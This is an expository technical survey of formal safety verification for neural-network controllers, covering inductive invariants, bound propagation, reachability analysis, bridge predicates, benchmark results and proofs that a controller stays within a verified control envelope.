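The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes the absolute value of x. Suppose we want to prove that its output stays below 1.5 for x in [−1, 1]. The simplest bounds are intervals, as in abstract interpretation. Both x and −x lie in [−1, 1], so each ReLU lies in [0, 1] and the sum lies in [0, 2]. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim.

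Splitting the region at 0 gives an exact bound. On [0, 1], the second unit is off and the first outputs x, so the sum lies in [0, 1]. On [−1, 0], the first unit is off and the second outputs −x, so the sum again lies in [0, 1]. The sum therefore lies in [0, 1] over the whole region, and the claim holds.

Intervals were too loose because they allowed x = 1 in one unit and x = −1 in the other, although both units take the same x. Linear bounds avoid this by bounding each unit with functions of x. When y is between −1 and 1, ReLU(y) lies below the line (y + 1)/2 and above the line y/2. Adding the upper lines for y = x and y = −x gives (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1, and adding the lower lines gives x/2 − x/2 = 0. This yields [0, 1] without any splitting. The bounds are looser for deeper networks, because each layer's lines add some slack.

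*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how a leading verifier combines these methods. The verifier first searches for a counterexample by following gradients. If it finds none, it works backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with its bounding lines until it has a linear bound in terms of the inputs. This takes about as much computation as a gradient. If the bound is inconclusive, the verifier cuts the region in two along one input and repeats the process on each half, discarding every piece where the bound proves the claim. A good input to cut along is the one for which the region's width times the slope in the linear bound is largest. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once.

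Cutting the input region works best with few inputs. Halving the range of every input gives 4,096 pieces for 12 inputs and over a million for 20. For larger networks, verifiers can instead split on whether a ReLU is on or off. The number of cases can then grow towards the 2ᴺ patterns, although verifiers don't need to split on units that the bounds show are always on or always off.

### No design to read the invariant from

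Programmers usually know why their loop works, and the invariant is often a precise statement of that reason. The division program preserves a = r + b·q because its author intended r to be what remains of a after q subtractions of b. Training adjusts a network's weights to improve a score, and nobody writes down why the result should be safe. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, call such networks "opaque to humans". Houdini derives candidate invariants from the program text, which is hard to do from a list of weights.

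For a car with a learned controller, physics still suggests the invariant 2Bp > v², which relates the car's gap and speed. But that invariant passed the step condition only because the original controller was designed to brake whenever accelerating would break it. A network may brake slightly late at some unusual combination of gap and speed, and then 2Bp > v² fails. Another invariant might still exist, but its shape would depend on where the network brakes late, which nobody knows in advance.

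### Good on average, unsafe somewhere

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error to maximise its expected reward. In the robot study by Amir and colleagues, the robot received +1 for reaching its target and −1 for a collision, lost 0.001 per step, and gained reward for getting closer to the target. Leaving aside the reward for progress, if one run in a thousand ends in a collision instead of at the target, the average reward falls by 0.002, as much as if every run took two extra steps. Removing the last rare collisions therefore raises the expected reward very little, whereas a safety property allows no collisions.

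A verifier checked the 780 robot controllers that had succeeded at least 96% of the time during training against six properties concerning collisions and endless loops, and 778 of them violated at least one. In a typical violation, some combination of sensor readings makes the robot drive into an obstacle straight ahead when it could have turned.

These checks examine one decision at a time, so an input that breaks a property might never arise in a real run, just as a counterexample to induction may be unreachable. But this robot has no map and can come across any arrangement of obstacles. Tests on a physical robot also confirmed flaws in the controllers the verifier had flagged.

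The navigation controllers in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) had average success rates above 90%, but some inputs led each of them to collide. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation* (2023), one property required the controller not to steer upwards when the top of the camera image was very bright. All 300 controllers trained with PPO, a standard training method, violated it, possibly because such images were rare in training.

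If the property is false, no invariant can prove it. But a failed search for an invariant doesn't show that the property is false, because the search can also fail when the system is safe and the proof is hard to find. The designers then have to look for a real violation. If they find one, they have to retrain the network, restrict the start states or override some of the network's actions.

### A network with memory

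A recurrent network stores values from one evaluation for use in the next, so its memory is part of the state. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz use a small example with one memory value m, which starts at 0. At each step the network takes an input x between −3 and 3, outputs ReLU(m + x) and stores the output as the new m. The claim is that the output stays below 16 for the first five steps.

One way to check this is to unroll the network, copying it once per step and connecting the copies. Five copies are manageable, but applications such as speaker recognition can have hundreds of steps, and the difficulty can grow exponentially with the size of the unrolled network. The alternative is to use an invariant on the memory, m ≤ 3(t − 1) at step t. It holds at t = 1, where m = 0. If it holds at step t, the output is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, the bound needed at the next step. The output is therefore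 at most 15 in the first five steps. The verifier needs only one copy of the network, with m and t as extra inputs. In the experiments of Jacoby and colleagues, this was orders of magnitude faster than the best existing method.

Their tool looks for invariants that fit a template, and it can't always succeed. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, study ReLU networks that take four numbers between 0 and 1 and return four more, which become the next input. They prove that such a network can simulate any computer program by storing the program's data in the digits of those numbers. How hard it is to decide whether the network can reach a given region depends on the limit on the number of steps:

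| Limit on the number of steps | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| A number written out as tally marks | NP-complete |
| A number written in binary | NEXP-complete, which is provably harder than polynomial time |
| None | Undecidable |

The same applies to a controller without memory, because its environment can store information. So for any class of formulas a checker can handle, some safe system has no inductive invariant in that class. Otherwise a computer could always determine whether a system is safe by trying every formula in the class while also searching for a run into the unsafe region, since one of the two searches would succeed.

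### Retraining voids the proof

Next contains every weight in the network, so the proof holds only for those weights. When a programmer changes one function, the proofs about the others often still hold. Retraining can change every weight at once, and the step condition must then be checked again over the whole region. The start and safety conditions do not mention the network, so they still hold for the old Inv.

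A new check can reuse work from an earlier one. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) describes a verifier that saves the pattern of splits that worked for the old network and starts the new proof from a modified version of it. This should help most when retraining changed the network only slightly. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) makes verification up to 1.9 times faster by reusing combinations of on/off settings that the verifier has already shown to be impossible. That method is for related questions about a single network, and the saved combinations may be wrong for a retrained one.

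### Properties of the network alone

Most work on verifying neural networks is open-loop, meaning it proves something about a single evaluation of the network. Closed-loop verification concerns the network and its environment acting on each other over time. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports on an annual open-loop competition. A typical task is to prove that the network's label for an image of a handwritten digit stays the same when each pixel changes by at most a small amount ε. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN won in 2025.

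This property, called local robustness, covers only inputs close to the chosen images. Even a property that covers all inputs may leave the closed loop unsafe. For example, suppose a network imitated the car controller that compared the gap only with the current braking distance. It would satisfy "brake whenever the gap is no larger than the braking distance" for every input, and its decision to accelerate when the gap is 9 m would be robust to small changes in the gap, but the cars would still collide.

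ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers compressed its large rule table into 45 neural networks of 300 ReLU units each. One much-studied property requires the system to command a turn if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that such properties do not cover how the aircraft responds to the turn or which command comes next.

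They tested the closed loop under favourable assumptions: perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys commands instantly, and another aircraft that flies straight at constant speed. They worked backwards, one second at a time, from all states in which the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude. They rounded the state to a grid before passing it to the network, so they only had to run the network at grid points. The search usually found a path to a near collision in less than a minute, and replaying such paths without the rounding also produced near collisions. In one case the aircraft was already moving out of the other's path when the system turned it back.

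Random testing rarely finds such cases. On average, 1.5 million simulations produced about 17 near collisions when both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, and 0.07 when they started at different altitudes and were closing vertically. Bak and Tran also proved the rounded system safe when the aircraft using it flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. In that proof, the states from which the backward search finds no path to a near collision form the weakest inductive invariant of the rounded system. The proof does not cover the original networks without rounding.

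Open-loop verification is still useful, because checking a step condition involves proving a fact about one evaluation of the network. But the closed loop determines which fact must be proved, and that fact can be hard even to state when the network reads camera images.

### Reachability analysis over a fixed time

Reachability analysis, the main alternative to finding an invariant, computes where the system can go. It starts with a set containing all start states. For each control period, it bounds the network's output over the current set, then computes a new set containing every state the environment could reach under those outputs. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the time covered.

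Nobody has to invent an invariant, but the computed sets are over-approximations, and the excess from one period carries over to the next. Suppose the state is a number x, the next state is x + u, and the network computes u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x), which equals −x. The true next state is always 0. But if x starts in [−1, 1], interval bounds put u in [−1, 1], so they put the next state in [−2, 2]. The interval doubles each period and reaches [−1024, 1024] after ten.

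The calculation allowed any output in the network's range at any state, including a push to the right when x is already at the right-hand end. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021) notes that some published methods overestimate the possible behavior in this way. With the linear bounds from earlier, scaled to the current interval, u lies within 0.5 of −x in the first period, so the next state is in [−0.5, 0.5]. The interval halves every period instead of doubling.

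Better tools use more flexible shapes than intervals and split the start set into pieces, which takes more computation. Exact sets can be computed for some systems, but the number of polytopes can grow exponentially with the number of neurons (Tran and Xiang, 2020, *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*). Frequent decisions can also make the computed sets less precise, because each decision adds a round of approximation. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) reports that current tools struggle with controllers that act at high frequency.

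A result for 5 seconds does not rule out a crash in the sixth unless a computed set fits entirely inside an earlier one. In that case, every run stays within the sets already computed, and together they form an inductive invariant.

### What the tools could prove in 2026

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition for tools that verify continuous and hybrid systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers systems with neural network controllers. CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach attempted 12 benchmarks, though not every tool attempted every benchmark. The networks had at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. By comparison, Tran and Xiang describe open-loop analyses of image classifiers with tens to hundreds of millions of parameters.

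The table shows seven of the benchmarks.

| Task | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control: keep a safe distance from a braking car | 5 s | All four tools proved it |
| Cart on a spring with a rotating weight: stay within bounds | 20 s | CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved it |
| Quadrotor: rise to a target height and stay there | 5 s | CORA and CROWN-Reach proved it; JuliaReach did so only for a much smaller start set |
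| Robot: avoid an obstacle and reach a goal | 6 s | All four tools proved it for a network trained to be robust, but only CORA and CROWN-Reach for an ordinary one |
| Airplane: stay within limits on position and angle | 2 s | False; CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach found violations |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 10 s | Only CORA proved it, with each start range cut to 40% of its width |
| Spacecraft docking: stay below a speed limit | 40 s | No tool proved it |

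The pole-balancing network acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in 10 seconds. Cutting each of four start ranges to 40% of its size leaves less than 3% of the original start set. In the docking task, simulations looked stable, but the set CORA computed "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty mainly to the nonlinear safety limit. JuliaReach could prove the property when it halved the range of starting speeds.

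In the robot task, training the network to be robust cut CORA's running time from 412 seconds to about 2 seconds. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach split the start set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour, while CORA took 33 seconds.

The cruise-control proof is much narrower than the car proof with the invariant 2Bp > v². It covers one scenario, in which the front car receives a fixed braking command and both cars start within speed ranges 0.2 m/s wide. The invariant proof has no such limits on time or starting speeds, although its front car keeps a constant speed and its controller follows a simple rule.

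Comparing immrax's results with those of the other tools requires care because it analyzes a different system. It models the network as responding continuously, whereas the others model it as reading the state at intervals and holding its output in between. immrax found a violation on a single-pendulum task that the other three tools proved safe.

The benchmarks were the same as in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025), which covered five tools. One of them, NNV, did not take part in 2026, and the other four proved and disproved essentially the same cases as before. The biggest change was in speed. After JuliaReach's developers reworked its libraries, its time on the 20-second cart task fell from 232 to 66 seconds, and its time on one double-pendulum task fell from 40 minutes to 14.

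## How is an invariant checked when a neural network chooses the actions?

When a neural network π controls a system, each step has two parts. The network chooses an action a = π(x) in state x, and the environment's response gives the next state x′. The step condition covers both parts at once, and in 2024 Zhou and Tripakis found no tool that could handle them together. An SMT solver accepts the whole formula, but a network with a few hundred units makes it too large to solve. A neural network verifier can handle the network, but those they tried could not express a relation such as x′ = x + 0.1a, which adds the network's input to its output. Environments with several possible next states were also an obstacle, because a network computes only one output for each input. They therefore split the condition, using the verifier for the network and the SMT solver for the environment.

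### The bridge predicate

Write Net for the relation a = π(x) and Env for the relation between x, a and x′. The step condition is then Inv ∧ Net ∧ Env ⇒ Inv′. Zhou and Tripakis introduce a formula they call the bridge predicate and replace the step condition with two claims:

- Network half: Inv ∧ Net ⇒ Bridge.
- Environment half: Bridge ∧ Env ⇒ Inv′.

Together the two halves imply the step condition. If a state satisfies Inv, then by the network half, the state and the action the network chooses there satisfy Bridge, and by the environment half, every successor satisfies Inv. A network verifier can prove the network half, and an SMT solver can prove the environment half because it doesn't contain the network. Bridge is the proposition that Floyd's method would attach to the arrow between two commands, with the network as the first command and the environment as the second.

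Whenever the step condition holds, a bridge exists, because Inv ∧ Net is one. But choosing Inv ∧ Net doesn't help, because the environment half then contains the whole network again. A useful bridge describes the network only as precisely as needed to prove that the next state stays inside Inv.

### Why the bridge must mention the network's input

Zhou and Tripakis use a small counter to show that the simplest bridge, which describes only the network's outputs, can fail. The state is an integer s that starts at 0. If the network outputs a negative number, the environment adds 1 to s, and otherwise it resets s to 0. The network outputs −1 when s is 0, 1 or 2, and 1 when s is 3. The state therefore cycles through 0, 1, 2 and 3, and 0 ≤ s ≤ 3 is an inductive invariant.

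The most precise true statement about the outputs alone is "a = −1 or a = 1". This bridge doesn't specify which output belongs to which state, so the environment half must hold for every state and action it allows. That half fails for s = 3 with a = −1, which gives s′ = 4. Any other bridge over the outputs alone must also allow both values, so the check fails with it too. Adding the condition 0 ≤ s ≤ 3 doesn't help, because s = 3 satisfies it.

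A bridge over both inputs and outputs keeps that information:

(0 ≤ s ≤ 2 and a = −1) or (s = 3 and a = 1).

In the first case s′ is 1, 2 or 3, and in the second it is 0, so the environment half holds. A car controller needs a bridge of the same kind. "The car either accelerates or brakes" is true of every action, but it is too weak to be the bridge because it allows the car to accelerate when the gap is 1 m.

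### Bound, check, then accept, refute or split

Zhou and Tripakis build the bridge automatically. They divide Inv into pieces and attach to each piece a bound on the network's outputs there. The bridge states that the state and action match one of these pairs. The network half then holds automatically, because the pieces cover Inv and each bound is correct for its piece. The algorithm starts with all of Inv as a single piece and repeats these steps:

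1. Take a piece and compute bounds on the network's outputs over it with AutoLIRPA, the bound-computing part of the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN.
2. Use the SMT solver Z3 to check whether every state in the piece, combined with every action within the bounds, leads to a state in Inv. If so, accept the piece and add it to the bridge.
3. Otherwise, check whether every such combination leads outside Inv. If so, the candidate is not inductive, and the algorithm stops.
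4. If neither holds, cut the piece in half along every variable and put the new pieces back on the list.

When the list is empty, the step condition holds.

For example, in the earlier system the network computes a = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x), the next state is x + a, and the candidate is −1 ≤ x ≤ 1. Over the whole candidate, interval bounds put a between −1 and 1, so x′ could be anywhere from −2 to 2. The algorithm can neither accept nor refute this piece, so it splits it at 0. For x in [0, 1], a lies between −1 and 0, so x′ lies between −1 and 1 and the algorithm accepts the piece. It accepts the other half in the same way. Reachability analysis with the same interval bounds produced a set that doubled in every period, but here the error cannot build up because each check starts from Inv instead of from the previous result.

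The algorithm may run forever. If the network moves some state exactly onto the edge of Inv, slightly loose bounds around that state may extend past the edge after every split. The algorithm can also fail to refute Inv when the environment is unpredictable. A state with one successor inside Inv and another outside violates the step condition, but step 3 requires every successor to be outside. The algorithm can then only keep splitting, unless it finds another piece whose successors all lie outside Inv.

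### The maze experiment

Zhou and Tripakis tested the method on an object that a network steers within a rectangle. The state is the object's position (x, y), the network outputs (a, b), and the next position is (x + 0.1a, y + 0.1b). The object starts with x between 0.3 and 0.4 and y between 0.6 and 0.7. The network should bring it to a square where both coordinates are between 0.8 and 0.9. The safety property is that x stays between 0.22 and 0.98 and y between 0.54 and 0.98.

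The researchers chose a slightly smaller rectangle as the candidate invariant, with x between 0.25 and 0.95 and y between 0.55 and 0.95. It contains the start states and lies within the safe region, so they only had to check the step condition. A second version of the task simulates noise by multiplying each movement by an unpredictable factor between 0.5 and 1. For each version, they trained networks of nine sizes, from two layers of 32 ReLU units (2×32) to two layers of 1,024.

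They compared their method with giving Z3 the whole step condition directly, with a one-hour limit. The table shows six of the nine sizes.

| Network | Direct check, no noise | Direct check, noise | Bridge method, no noise | Bridge method, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×32 | 52 s | 40 s | 0.7 s | 0.8 s |
| 2×48 | 410 s | 3,002 s | 0.5 s | 0.4 s |
| 2×56 | 1,204 s | over 1 hour | 0.4 s | 0.5 s |
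| 2×64 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 0.8 s | 0.6 s |
| 2×128 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 2.2 s (refuted) | 1.4 s |
| 2×1024 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 1.9 s | 5.2 s |

The bridge method settled all 18 cases, proving 17 candidates inductive and refuting one. The slowest case took 102 splits. Each split turns one rectangle into four, so the algorithm examined 409 rectangles, and the resulting bridge has 307 pieces. Larger networks did not always need more splits. Without noise, the 2×512 network needed 60 and the 2×1024 network needed 38.

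The refuted candidate was for the 2×128 network without noise. The object can leave the rectangle in one step from some position inside it, but it may never reach that position from its start region. Both reachability tools tested on the networks without noise, NNV and JuliaReach, proved the 2×128 network safe for 50 steps. A different candidate might prove it safe for unlimited time.

The reachability tools failed on other networks because their over-approximations extended beyond the safe region. NNV failed on 2×40 and 2×512, and JuliaReach failed on 2×512 and 2×1024. The invariant proves all three networks safe for any number of steps. According to the paper's appendix, the invariant method verified safety in every scenario, but that does not account for the refuted candidate.

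These times are fast because the problem has only two state variables. Each split halves the range of every variable, so it produces 4 pieces with two variables, 64 with six and 4,096 with twelve. The model also uses discrete time steps, so the proof covers only the object's position at each step. That is enough here if the object moves in a straight line between decisions, because a line between two points of a rectangle stays inside it and the maze has no inner walls. The property doesn't require the object to reach its target, so a network that always outputs zero would pass.

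The biggest limitation is that a person supplied the candidate invariant. A rectangle slightly smaller than the safe region is easy to guess, but often no rectangle is an invariant. In the car-following example, no rectangle of gaps and speeds that includes a positive closing speed is an invariant, because if the car is still closing in at the rectangle's smallest gap, the gap immediately shrinks below it.

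### Simple bounds for network-traffic controllers

*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) was an early attempt to find the candidate invariant automatically. Its tool, whiRL 2.0, verifies learned controllers for computer networks. One of these, Aurora, sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet, with the aim of avoiding congestion. Aurora's neural network has 30 inputs, three statistics about each of the last ten decisions, and a single hidden layer of 48 ReLU units. A positive output raises the sending rate and a negative one lowers it.

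Aurora should not lower its sending rate when conditions are excellent, meaning that delays are steady and close to their minimum and all data arrives at the rate it was sent. Earlier work showed that Aurora can violate this property, so whiRL 2.0 measures how badly. It fixes the inputs to excellent conditions and runs a binary search for the lowest possible output, using a network verifier at each step to check whether the output can be as low as a given value. Within seconds, this gives a proven limit on how sharply Aurora can lower its rate under these conditions.

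The tool can also fix the output and search over the inputs. Amir and colleagues used this to find how much faster than the arrival rate a computer must send data before Aurora always slows it down. They trained several copies of Aurora to about the same reward, but found that the copies followed different rules. Some depended on the ratio between the highest and lowest values in the recent history, and others on the values themselves.

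These limits are invariants only in a weak sense, because every state in the model is a start state and an invariant must therefore be true in every state. Finding one amounts to proving a fact about a single evaluation of the network. Zhou and Tripakis point out that this shortcut relies on special features of network-traffic systems. It would not work for the maze network, which is safe only because the object never gets close enough to the edge to leave.

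For properties that involve several decisions, whiRL 2.0 uses k-induction with one copy of the network per step. With two copies, whiRL 2.0 took a few seconds to prove that Aurora eventually raises its rate if conditions stay excellent. Proving that Aurora eventually lowers its rate under poor conditions needed five copies and about 4.5 hours, even though the network has only 48 hidden units.

A later paper, *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024), reports that the whiRL work encoded one of Aurora's properties incorrectly and that its developers confirmed the mistake.

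### Changing the variables until a box fits

Network verifiers handle boxes most easily, but the invariant of a real system usually has curved edges. Sometimes a change of variables straightens them. In the car-following example, we can replace the gap p with q = 2Bp − v² and keep the closing speed v. The curved condition 2Bp > v² then becomes q > 0, which is one side of a box. We lose no information, because p = (q + v²)/(2B).

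Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, train a neural network to find such a change of variables for a controller that they are not allowed to alter. They have in mind a regulator who must assess a finished product. They use an invertible network, which is built so that its inputs can always be computed from its outputs. Call it T. The method has three steps:

1. Fix the candidate as the cube in which every transformed variable is between −1 and 1.
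2. Train T so that runs starting in the cube stay inside it for the next three steps, with a small margin. The training points come from the inside and surface of the cube, from a search for the worst exits, and from points that caused trouble earlier.
3. Combine the inverse of T, the controller, the environment and T into one function, which maps one transformed state to the next. Use alpha-beta-CROWN to prove that this function maps the cube into itself.

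If the proof succeeds, the set of original states that T maps into the cube is forward-invariant, because the proof shows that T also maps the successor x′ of any such state x into the cube. T is trained only on sampled points, but a bad T only makes the proof fail, as does a bad guess from a language model.

Here the verifier handles the controller and the environment together, which Zhou and Tripakis could not get the tools to do in 2024. The bridge is still useful if the environment is unpredictable or uses operations that the verifier doesn't support.

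Song and colleagues tested the method on a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, and an aircraft that takes off and lands vertically. They compared the size of each set they found with the size of a box that experts had chosen as desirable.

| System | State variables | Units in the controller | Sets found | Size relative to the experts' box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 128 | 20 of 20 | 52% to 73% |
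| Cart and pole | 4 | 128 | 20 of 20 | 4% to 150% |
| Aircraft | 6 | 24 | 5 of 5 | 0.016% to 0.025% |

The comparison method found no sets, but it was designed to adjust the controller and the certificate together, and here the controller was fixed. Its failure is therefore weak evidence of how hard the problem is.

A state drawn at random from the experts' box has at most about a 1 in 4,000 chance of being covered by the sets for the aircraft. The sets are also thin, spanning about half or more of the range the experts wanted in most variables but filling very little of the space in between.

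The trials establish only the step condition, and they specified no unsafe states. Every set found for the pendulum spans at least 0.82 in the first variable, while the experts' box spans 0.6, so none of these sets would prove safety if the states outside that box were unsafe. The proof also covers only the moments when the controller acts. Song and colleagues explain that one can bound how far the state strays between those moments and enlarge the set by that amount before checking that it avoids the unsafe states.

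### Which states can any controller keep safe?

If no invariant is found for a network, the network may be choosing unsafe actions, or the environment may make it impossible for any controller to stay safe. To tell these cases apart, we can look for a controlled invariant set, which is a set of safe states where each state has at least one action that keeps the system in the set. The largest such set contains every state from which some controller could stay safe forever. It also contains every safety invariant of every network controller, because the network's actions always keep the system inside its invariant. When the dynamics are known, CESAR searches for a formula that describes this largest set.

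*Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (Ye, Zhang and Xu, 2026) approximates this set when the neural network is part of the plant rather than the controller. The next state is f₀(x, a) + N(x, a), where f₀ is a known formula and N is a network trained to predict the formula's error.

The algorithm resembles Houdini but uses boxes instead of guessed formulas. It starts with the whole permitted region and looks for a single action that takes every state of a box into the current set. If there is one, it keeps the box. Otherwise it cuts the box in two and tries again, discarding any box that still fails at a minimum size. It repeats this over the remaining boxes until a round removes nothing. Every remaining box then has an action that leads back into the set, so the set is controlled invariant. It may not be the largest such set, because a discarded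 box may contain states that a finer division would have kept. A second procedure identifies discarded boxes that are certainly outside the largest set, and the other discarded boxes remain undecided.

The algorithm needs to test only finitely many actions, even though infinitely many are possible. For a given box, it computes lower and upper limits on the next state that are linear in the action. Suppose that the current set is [0, 4] and the next state lies between a + 1 and a + 2. The next state is certain to stay in the set if both limits lie in it. Whether they do can change only where one of them crosses 0 or 4, which happens at a = −2, −1, 2 and 3, so the algorithm tests one action in each interval between these points. The test between −1 and 2 succeeds. With several action variables, the crossing points become lines or planes, and the algorithm tests one action in each region between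 them.

Both test problems have two state variables. In the first, a network with layers of 8 and 4 units imitates a simple model of a car that has to stay in its lane. The computation took less than 4 seconds at every resolution. In the second, a network with three layers of 256 units has learned a turbulent flow that an object moves through. The computation took 80 seconds with each side of the region divided into 1,024 parts, and 2,056 seconds with 4,096 parts.

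The guarantee applies to the learned model, and the real car or flow may behave differently. The lane-keeping network has a very small average error, but proving an invariant for the real system requires a limit on the worst error in each step. Ye and colleagues leave this uncertainty about the model for future work. An earlier paper, *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025), also builds the set from boxes, but it finds the action by solving an optimisation problem and only handles systems whose dynamics consist entirely of a ReLU network.

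### Time limits, dimensions and network size

Some recent methods for neural networks in closed loop guarantee safety only for a limited time. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines two searches. One computes the sets of states the system can reach from the start, and the other works backwards from the unsafe states. For a cart on a spring, 15 steps forwards and 5 steps backwards cover a run of 20 steps. The system is safe for all 20 steps if the forward sets avoid the unsafe states and the last one also avoids every state found by the backward search.

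If the backward search stopped finding new states, the remaining states would form an inductive invariant, as in Bak and Tran's proof for the aircraft collision-avoidance system. FABRIC stops after two to five backward steps, so it proves nothing about later times. FABRIC was up to 7.6 times as fast as forward search alone on a car model, but slower on the cart. The newer verifier in *Closing the Loop* (2026) also fixes the number of steps in advance.

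All five methods in this table treat time as discrete.

| Work | What it proves or finds | State variables | Network | Steps covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Tripakis | Whether a given rectangle is inductive | 2 | 64 to 2,048 units | Unlimited |
| Amir and colleagues | Limits on a controller's decisions | 30 network inputs | 48 hidden units in Aurora | Unlimited |
| Song and colleagues | A forward-invariant set for a fixed controller | 2, 4 or 6 | 128 or 24 units | Unlimited |
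| Ye and colleagues | States that some controller can keep safe | 2 | 12 or 768 units, in the plant | Unlimited |
| Akinwande and colleagues | Safety and reaching a goal | 4 or 6 | Half to twice the size of ARCH-COMP controllers | 10 to 50 |

The largest networks with proofs that hold for unlimited time are in systems with two state variables, while the controller for the six-variable aircraft has only 24 units. Aurora has 30 inputs, but it isn't comparable because its invariants don't depend on how the environment responds.

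Physical systems that evolve in continuous time call for a different tool. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) divides the work much as the bridge does, but uses a proof assistant instead of an SMT solver for the physical system. A network verifier proves a property of the network, and a language called Vehicle makes that property available as a fact in the proof assistant. The rest is an ordinary mathematical proof, which can use arguments about differential equations. The paper reports a proof in Rocq that a continuous system with a neural component stays safe for unlimited time, and describes it as the first of its kind in any proof assistant. Reachability tools, according to the paper, rarely get beyond a few hundred steps. The drawback is that someone has to find the invariant and guide the proof about the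 physical system.

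## Can a neural network inherit a safety proof made without it?

A bridge predicate is specific to one network, so we have to check the environment again for each new network. We can avoid this by starting from a proof that doesn't involve a network. A control envelope, like those that CESAR computes, specifies which actions are allowed in each state without choosing among them. If we prove that every controller that stays within the envelope is safe, the proof also covers any trained network that picks an allowed action in every state of the envelope's invariant.

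Suppose the car from the earlier example is closing in at 10 m/s with a gap of 9.5 m. It can brake at 6 m/s² and makes a decision every 0.1 s. Full braking is always allowed. Coasting is allowed here because it needs a gap of more than 9.33 m, which is the braking distance of 8.33 m plus the 1 m that the car closes before its next decision. Accelerating at 2 m/s² is not allowed because it needs more than 9.68 m. A network that can output any acceleration stays within the envelope in this state if its output is at most about 0.96 m/s². We need to know nothing else about the network in this state, but we need the corresponding fact for every other state that satisfies the invariant 2Bp > v².

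### From an envelope to a question about the network

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, turned this idea into a method called VerSAILLE. It starts from an envelope with a proof in differential dynamic logic (dL), which an engineer may have written by hand, taken from the literature or obtained from CESAR. A technique from Mitsch and Platzer's *ModelPlex* (2016) then converts the envelope into a monitor formula. This is a piece of arithmetic about the current state and a proposed action, and it is true only if the envelope allows that action. For the car, the formula is true of an acceleration a in three cases:

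- a = −B, which is full braking.
- a = 0 and 2B(p − vT) > v².
- a lies between −B and A, and 2B(p − vT − aT²/2) > (v + aT)². If the closing speed would fall to zero before the next decision, the gap must also still be positive at that moment.

The last requirement is new. When the car accelerates, 2Bp − v² is lowest at one end of the control cycle, so checking the two ends is enough. When it brakes gently, 2Bp − v² can be lowest in the middle of the cycle, when the closing speed reaches zero. The gap is then p − v²/(2|a|).

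VerSAILLE uses a neural network verifier to check whether there is any state that satisfies the invariant but where the network's output makes the monitor formula false. According to Teuber and colleagues' soundness theorem, if a sound verifier proves that no such state exists, the system controlled by the network is safe for unlimited time.

The proof is the usual induction. The start states satisfy the invariant. If the current state satisfies it, the network's action passes the monitor, so the envelope also allows that action in that state. Any physical behaviour that follows is therefore also possible under the envelope, which has been proved to keep the system safe and end the cycle inside the invariant. To state this in dL, Teuber and colleagues describe the network as a hybrid program that behaves identically. Nobody has to reason about that program in the prover, because the verifier's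 result is enough.

The monitor formula is a bridge predicate in the sense of the previous section. The verifier proves the network half. The dL proof has already settled the environment half, in continuous time and for every network at once, so only the network half needs a new check after retraining. Because the bridge is not tailored to any particular network, a network that is safe for reasons the envelope does not capture will fail the check. The check can also fail because of a state that the network never reaches, as with any counterexample to induction.

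Networks are reliable only on inputs like those in their training data, so VerSAILLE lets the user limit each variable to a range. It adds a test to the model that discards any run that leaves the range. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about those runs.

### Polynomial conditions and linear verifiers

The car's query contains squares and products, joined by "and" and "or" in no particular pattern. Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions in a fixed layout. Teuber and colleagues bridge this gap with an algorithm called Mosaic, which works in four steps:

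1. Enclose each polynomial condition between linear ones. Take p ≥ v²/200, which is the car's condition for B = 100, and closing speeds from 0 to 100. If v is at most 50, p ≥ 12.5 is enough to guarantee it, and if v is above 50, p ≥ 50 is enough. Looser linear conditions enclose it from the other side. Mosaic adds all of these to the query and keeps the original condition too.
2. Cut the input space into tiles that do not overlap, so that each tile has a single linear query in the layout the verifier accepts.
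3. Run an existing verifier, nnenum, on each tile. It lists every region that contains a counterexample to the linear query. Within one region, every ReLU unit is either on throughout or off throughout, so the network there is a single linear formula.
4. For each region, put that linear formula in place of the network and let an SMT solver test the original polynomial conditions. This removes false alarms that come from the approximation in the first step.

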